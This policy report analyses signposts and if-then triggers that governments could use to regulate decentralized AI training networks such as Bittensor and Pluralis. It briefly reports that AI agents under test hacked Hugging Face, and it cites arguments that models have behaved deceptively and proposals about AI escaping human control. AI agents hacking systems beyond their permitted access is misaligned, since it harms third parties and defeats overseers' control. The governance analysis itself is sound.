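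A good indicator must be hard to manipulate in either direction. Parameter counts are too easy to inflate. A trigger at 100 billion parameters would have been met in July 2025 by the barely trained model that 0G Labs advertised. People outside the projects must also be able to measure the indicator, and it must change early enough for the change to be noticed and checked, and the measure put in place, before harm occurs. Reports of attacks carried out with a decentralized model would be clear evidence, but they would come too late.

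### If-then commitments

AI companies also use triggers. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises to have specific protections in place if a model gains a given capability. Like the blueprint from Bommasani and colleagues, such promises do not require agreement on whether serious risks are imminent. When the Carnegie Endowment published the paper in September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already had fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would establish one by the AI summit in France the following year. In a second paper that December, Karnofsky added that a company would delay deployment if needed.

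Companies have since shown that they can pause training, but they have set the terms themselves. OpenAI paused frontier training in September 2026, two months after it disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, and restarted on 1 October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will train without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would be, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it has met that condition.

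*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a harsher criticism. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior, argues that models have since done this, and concludes that companies should pause. Because the commitment was invented in hindsight, the post does not show that any company broke a promise. But it does illustrate a weakness of vague triggers, which is that models' behavior can look slightly more deceptive each year without reaching a clear point at which anyone has to act.

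If-then commitments need someone who can promise to stop, and a volunteer network without an operator has nobody to make that promise. A government would have to measure the condition and carry out the response itself.

### Covenant AI's departure

Bittensor, the blockchain network that coordinated Covenant-72B, consists of many subnets, which are separate competitions where an owner sets a task and participants earn tokens for doing it well. Covenant AI ran three subnets. On 9 April 2026, about a month after it presented its record model, it announced that it was leaving Bittensor.

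The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports the reasons Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, gave for leaving Bittensor. He accused Jacob Steeves, who according to Fortune founded Bittensor in 2019, of keeping effective control of a network that no one is supposed to control. Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removed the company's right to moderate its own channels, and sold tokens conspicuously to put pressure on it. The German news site BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations, and Steeves did not address them directly.

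Part of the complaint fits what is known about how the network works. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation operates the machines that validate the blockchain, and only a small group called the Triumvirate can upgrade it. A few parties therefore control the network, though this does not show that Steeves controls it alone.

Accounts of what happened next come from sources with an interest in the network. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, says community members restarted all three subnets from open-source code without a central operator. *Teutonic Is Live*, on the Bittensor enthusiast site TAO Daily, says Steeves himself rebuilt the training subnet from scratch within four days and renamed it Teutonic. He promised a trillion-parameter model,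 and BlockEden.xyz expected the subnet to start training it in the second half of May.

The subnet spent the summer producing a model with 8.6 billion parameters, and no trillion-parameter model appears to have followed by December. The code was public, the method had worked at 72 billion parameters and the network was still paying contributors, but the subnet published no larger run in the eight months after its most experienced team left. An official extrapolating fivefold annual growth from Covenant-72B would have expected a run of about 1.6×10^24 FLOP by December.

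Covenant AI's departure probably doesn't fully explain the stall. Covenant AI had already attracted fewer peers than planned, and training a model 14 times larger would have been difficult for it too. BlockEden.xyz points out that researchers had tested most of the relevant methods only on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The stall may also be temporary. Dare said his team would continue outside Bittensor, and OpenAgents says in *OAPN #3* that some people connected with the subnet have moved towards its network, a claim that helps it recruit. A tracker should therefore follow the teams as well as the networks.

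Steeves responded to the departure by proposing that subnet owners lock up their tokens for long periods to keep their votes and ownership. He said investors would then see well in advance when an owner had unlocked them. If Bittensor adopts this, officials could also treat the unlocking as a sign that an operator may be about to leave.

A network's stability also depends on money. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that Bittensor's payments fell from 7,200 to 3,600 TAO a day in December 2025. At $294 per TAO, the price shortly after Covenant AI's announcement, the lower rate was worth about $1.1 million a day, or $106 million over 100 days. By the earlier estimate, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million. The network could thus have paid for such a run with a fifth of those payments, but it divides them among many subnets, and only subnets that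 attract more money than they lose receive anything. Contributors would also have to sell many of the tokens, which would lower the price.

### Control that compute figures miss

Two training runs that use the same compute can differ greatly in who controls the model. Every peer in Covenant-72B had a full copy. In Pluralis-8B, each contributor held only one of seven stages, but a patient attacker could leave and rejoin such a network under new names until it had copied them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) describes a way to make stages collected like this useless.

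Neighboring stages of a model pass numbers to each other. The method multiplies the output of one stage by a random matrix T and the input of the next by its inverse, T^-1. The matrices cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same. Each machine merges its matrix into its parameters and then discards it, and the network repeats this with a new matrix at short intervals. Stages that an attacker copied at different times don't work together because their matrices don't cancel.

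Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research applied 10,000 of these changes to two existing models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed responses by 3%, and the changes added 1.6% to training time. An attacker who combined mismatched stages and retrained the result needed at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch.

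How well the method protects the model depends on the attacker's share of the machines. Suppose an attacker controls a share p, the network runs R copies of each of S stages, and it changes the matrices T times (T here is a count, not the matrix). The attacker's chance of collecting every stage is roughly (p × R × T)^S without the method and (T − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S with it. With seven stages, ten copies and an attacker who has 0.1% of the machines, an unprotected network would lose its model after about 100 intervals of 30 seconds, or 50 minutes. A protected network would have about a one in 400,000 chance of losing it over a 40-day run. An attacker with 1% of the machines, however, would probably succeed within two days even against the protected network. The formulas assume the attacker can constantly take new places, so a network that admitted newcomers slowly would be safer.

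If the method works for large models, nobody could publish or steal the finished weights, which would prevent the irreversible step that most worries advocates of early action. Inspectors could not examine the parameters either, and the model would remain in use as long as enough participants kept their machines running. Long and colleagues have a commercial aim. If a model can be used only through one network, that network can charge for access and share the income with contributors, so the method could also attract hardware that volunteers do not supply.

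A compute figure would not show who can assemble the weights, stop the run or change the software, so officials would have to ask. For Pluralis-8B, the answer was still the company. Avraham and colleagues explain that Pluralis ran machines in every stage and saved regular checkpoints (copies of the parameters), so it could presumably have assembled the model even though no contributor could.

According to Blockworks, Steeves released a roadmap in June 2026 that aims to give up this kind of control and fully decentralize Bittensor's protocol by around December 2027. Such plans often slip. But the Chip Security Act had still not passed 19 months after its introduction, so a government that wants a law requiring every network to keep a responsible operator may already have too little time to pass it.

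### The signposts and their latest values

The table lists eight signposts, with values as of December 2026 unless it gives another date.

| Signpost | Latest value | Source | Measurement delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest completed run | About 4.8×10^23 FLOP (March 2026) | Lidin and colleagues | Months, for the run and then the paper | Misses unpublished runs |
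| Sustained speed of active networks | 9×10^17 FLOP/s (December 2025), or 7×10^16 from training details; a frontier site reaches 3×10^20 | Epoch AI; Lidin and colleagues | Days, if the project has a public dashboard | Two methods differ 13-fold |
| Capability lag | About 32 months behind open-weight models on MMLU, which are less than a year behind closed ones | Lidin and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues | Weeks after a release | Developers can train for a test |
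| Efficiency with many participants | 63% of a data center's, with about 60 machines at once | Avraham and colleagues | Months | No results yet for thousands of machines |
| Share of consumer hardware | Most of 330 machines in Pluralis-8B, none in Covenant-72B | Avraham and colleagues; Lidin and colleagues | Months | Few runs to compare |
| Who holds the weights or can stop the run | Pluralis could stop its run; a small group can upgrade Bittensor | Avraham and colleagues; Blockworks | Weeks | Formal and actual control can differ |
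| Funding and network stability | 3,600 TAO a day, worth $1.1 million (April 2026) | BTC-ECHO; The Block | Hours for prices, longer for departures | Prices move for unrelated reasons |
| Share of AI chips with a known owner | No public figure | None | A year or more, until a registry exists | Needs chip sellers and owners to cooperate |

Efficiency is worth tracking because a small experiment can reveal a change before anyone attempts a large run. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated machines that differed tenfold in speed. It worsened only when fewer than about 85% of machines completed the regular parameter exchange, and it recovered once the failing machines were removed. During the main run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without halting it. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a project would need roughly 8,000 contributor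 machines of this kind at once, in addition to a larger share from the company. A run that stayed efficient with even 600 would be an important warning.

Consumer hardware matters because training on it could escape several measures. A registry of data-center chips would not list gaming cards, and a cloud provider cannot check a computer in someone's home. According to the press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (BrandingBuzz.Agency, 2026), the Bittensor project Chutes reported training an 8-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards for $6,500. The release doesn't give the amount of training text or a test score, so the low cost may only reflect a short training run.

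The share of chips with a known owner is the most useful figure not yet available. Even if officials knew who owned 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 1% would be enough for many training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Officials would therefore need to know both how many chips are unaccounted for and where they are concentrated.

### A worked trigger

Suppose a government wants cluster registration to be working before a decentralized run reaches 10^25 FLOP, and it chooses a smaller completed run of T FLOP as the trigger. If runs grow by a factor of g each year, the government will have log(10^25 ÷ T) ÷ log(g) years of warning.

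| Trigger | Warning at 20x a year | Warning at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10^23 FLOP | 12 months | 22 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 9 months | 17 months |
| 2×10^24 FLOP | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5×10^24 FLOP | 3 months | 5 months |

Cluster registration takes about a year to set up. With a trigger of 10^24 FLOP, it would be ready five months early at fivefold growth and three months late at 20-fold growth. A tracker also needs time to learn of a run and estimate its size. If that takes three months, registration would be ready only two months early at fivefold growth and six months late at 20-fold growth.

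The same calculation can be used to set the trigger. For a lead time of L years, a measurement delay of d years and annual growth by a factor of g, the trigger should be no higher than 10^25 ÷ g^(L + d) FLOP. With a one-year lead time and a three-month delay, that is 1.3×10^24 FLOP at fivefold growth and 2.4×10^23 at 20-fold growth. Covenant-72B's training compute is already twice the lower figure, so a government that expected 20-fold growth should have started by March 2026.

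Published runs have grown more slowly than either rate since then. At 20-fold growth, the largest would have reached about 4.5×10^24 FLOP by December. Even fivefold growth would have produced a run of 10^24 FLOP by late August, but no run of that size has been published. A trigger of 10^24 FLOP therefore still leaves some warning. Governments can make this trigger safer by drafting the rules and choosing an agency beforehand. If that cut the remaining lead time to five months, the trigger would give enough warning at both growth rates, even with the three-month delay.

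All these figures assume that runs grow in steps. A project that went directly from the size of Covenant-72B to 10^25 FLOP would set off the trigger only when it had finished. A second trigger based on speed would help because it could detect such a run near its start. The threshold could be about 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s sustained for two weeks, since a run needs that speed to perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. But officials would have to specify how to calculate the speed. Epoch AI's figure for Covenant AI's network in December 2025 was more than seven times this threshold and would have raised a false alarm, while the average implied by the training details was well below it.

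The response must also suit how the run's chips are distributed. Requiring large clusters to register would miss a run made up of single eight-chip servers, so in that case governments would do better to pool cloud providers' records of small customers. Officials should therefore record how many chips each participant has, as well as the size of the run.

### Automatic or discretionary triggers

A legislature can make a measure take effect automatically once an agency certifies that an indicator has reached its threshold, or it can leave the response to officials. An automatic trigger avoids a new political fight after the warning and tells developers what to expect. But it also imposes legal duties when the threshold is outdated or the measurement is wrong. Officials with discretion can allow for such errors, but they can also delay indefinitely.

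*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, a 2024 article reposted on a forum, is an extreme example of the discretionary approach. Under its proposal, powerful countries would agree on commitments that apply when AI comes too close to escaping human control, and government AI safety institutes would decide when that is. One reader objected that this leaves the crucial details for later. Delegation is reasonable when the evidence is technical and changes quickly, but a treaty that sets no method or deadline would let each country dispute any finding it found inconvenient.

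The number of signposts required to trigger a measure should depend on how burdensome the measure is. Suppose two signposts each miss 20% of real threats and raise false alarms in 20% of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. If either one is enough to trigger a measure, the government misses only 4% of threats but acts unnecessarily in 36% of harmless cases. If both are required, it misses 36% of threats but acts unnecessarily in only 4% of harmless cases. Signposts that rely on the same project announcements will tend to be wrong together, so combining them would help less.

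Reporting duties and registration impose little burden and are easy to withdraw, so a single indicator should be enough to trigger them, and the trigger can be automatic. A license requirement or a ban should require at least two different kinds of evidence. One suitable combination is evidence that a training network is close to producing a dangerous ability that no published model has, and evidence that no one can stop the run any longer. Even then, it would be better for the trigger to force a decision than to impose the restriction automatically. The agency could have 60 days to adopt the restriction or publish its reasons for not doing so. This would prevent officials from ignoring the warning while still letting them correct a mistake.

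### Runs that no tracker sees

A public tracker can miss a model even when its developers are not hiding it. Bittensor's summer model, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, came from a 70-day competition. Participants trained the current best model further, on data and hardware of their choice, and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best model only if it predicted the same passages better by a statistically reliable margin, which happened in 203 of 2,163 contests. The best version was the 191st winner, so its training was spread over a long chain of private efforts, and Dendrite Holdings does not give a total for the compute.

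Teutonic-I reportedly scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters. Nobody has independently reproduced the result, and Dendrite Holdings does not document whether the training data contained the test questions. Participants could also have trained on text from stronger models. If the score is right, decentralized models improved in 2026 while the compute of the largest published run did not change. This is a good reason to track capability separately from compute, with tests that an outside group runs and keeps partly secret.

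A network open to everyone has to advertise for participants, so a developer who wants secrecy would more likely train with a small group of trusted partners, or alone on servers rented under many names. Public announcements would not reveal either, but chip purchase records, pooled cloud records and whistleblowers might. A tracker should therefore not treat a lack of announcements as evidence that no run is taking place.

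Officials could estimate how many training runs they miss by comparing two separate lists. Suppose a public tracker lists 20 runs above a certain size, cloud records reveal 10, and 8 appear on both. The tracker found 80% of the runs in the cloud records, which suggests about 25 in total, including 3 that neither list contains. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. It assumes being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. Developers who hide from a tracker will probably hide from cloud providers too, so the true number would be higher.

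### Who should keep the record

Epoch AI already does much of this work. It reviewed more than 100 papers for its 2025 article and published an annotated database of them. Anyone can check its estimates, and because it has no power to regulate, it gains no authority when a trigger is met. But it cannot require projects to answer questions or cloud providers to share their records. Pluralis has a public dashboard, but a project that reports on itself could change its method or stop publishing once a trigger made its figures inconvenient.

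A sensible arrangement would divide the work among three bodies. An independent group would publish estimates of compute, speed and capability, along with its methods and every correction. A government agency with technical staff would hold the confidential records on chips and cloud customers, and check the public estimates against them. A different body should decide on restrictions, because an agency that gains powers when a trigger is met has an incentive to conclude that it has been met. Countries would also need to exchange their records, since a network spanning several of them could stay below the trigger in each while exceeding it in total.
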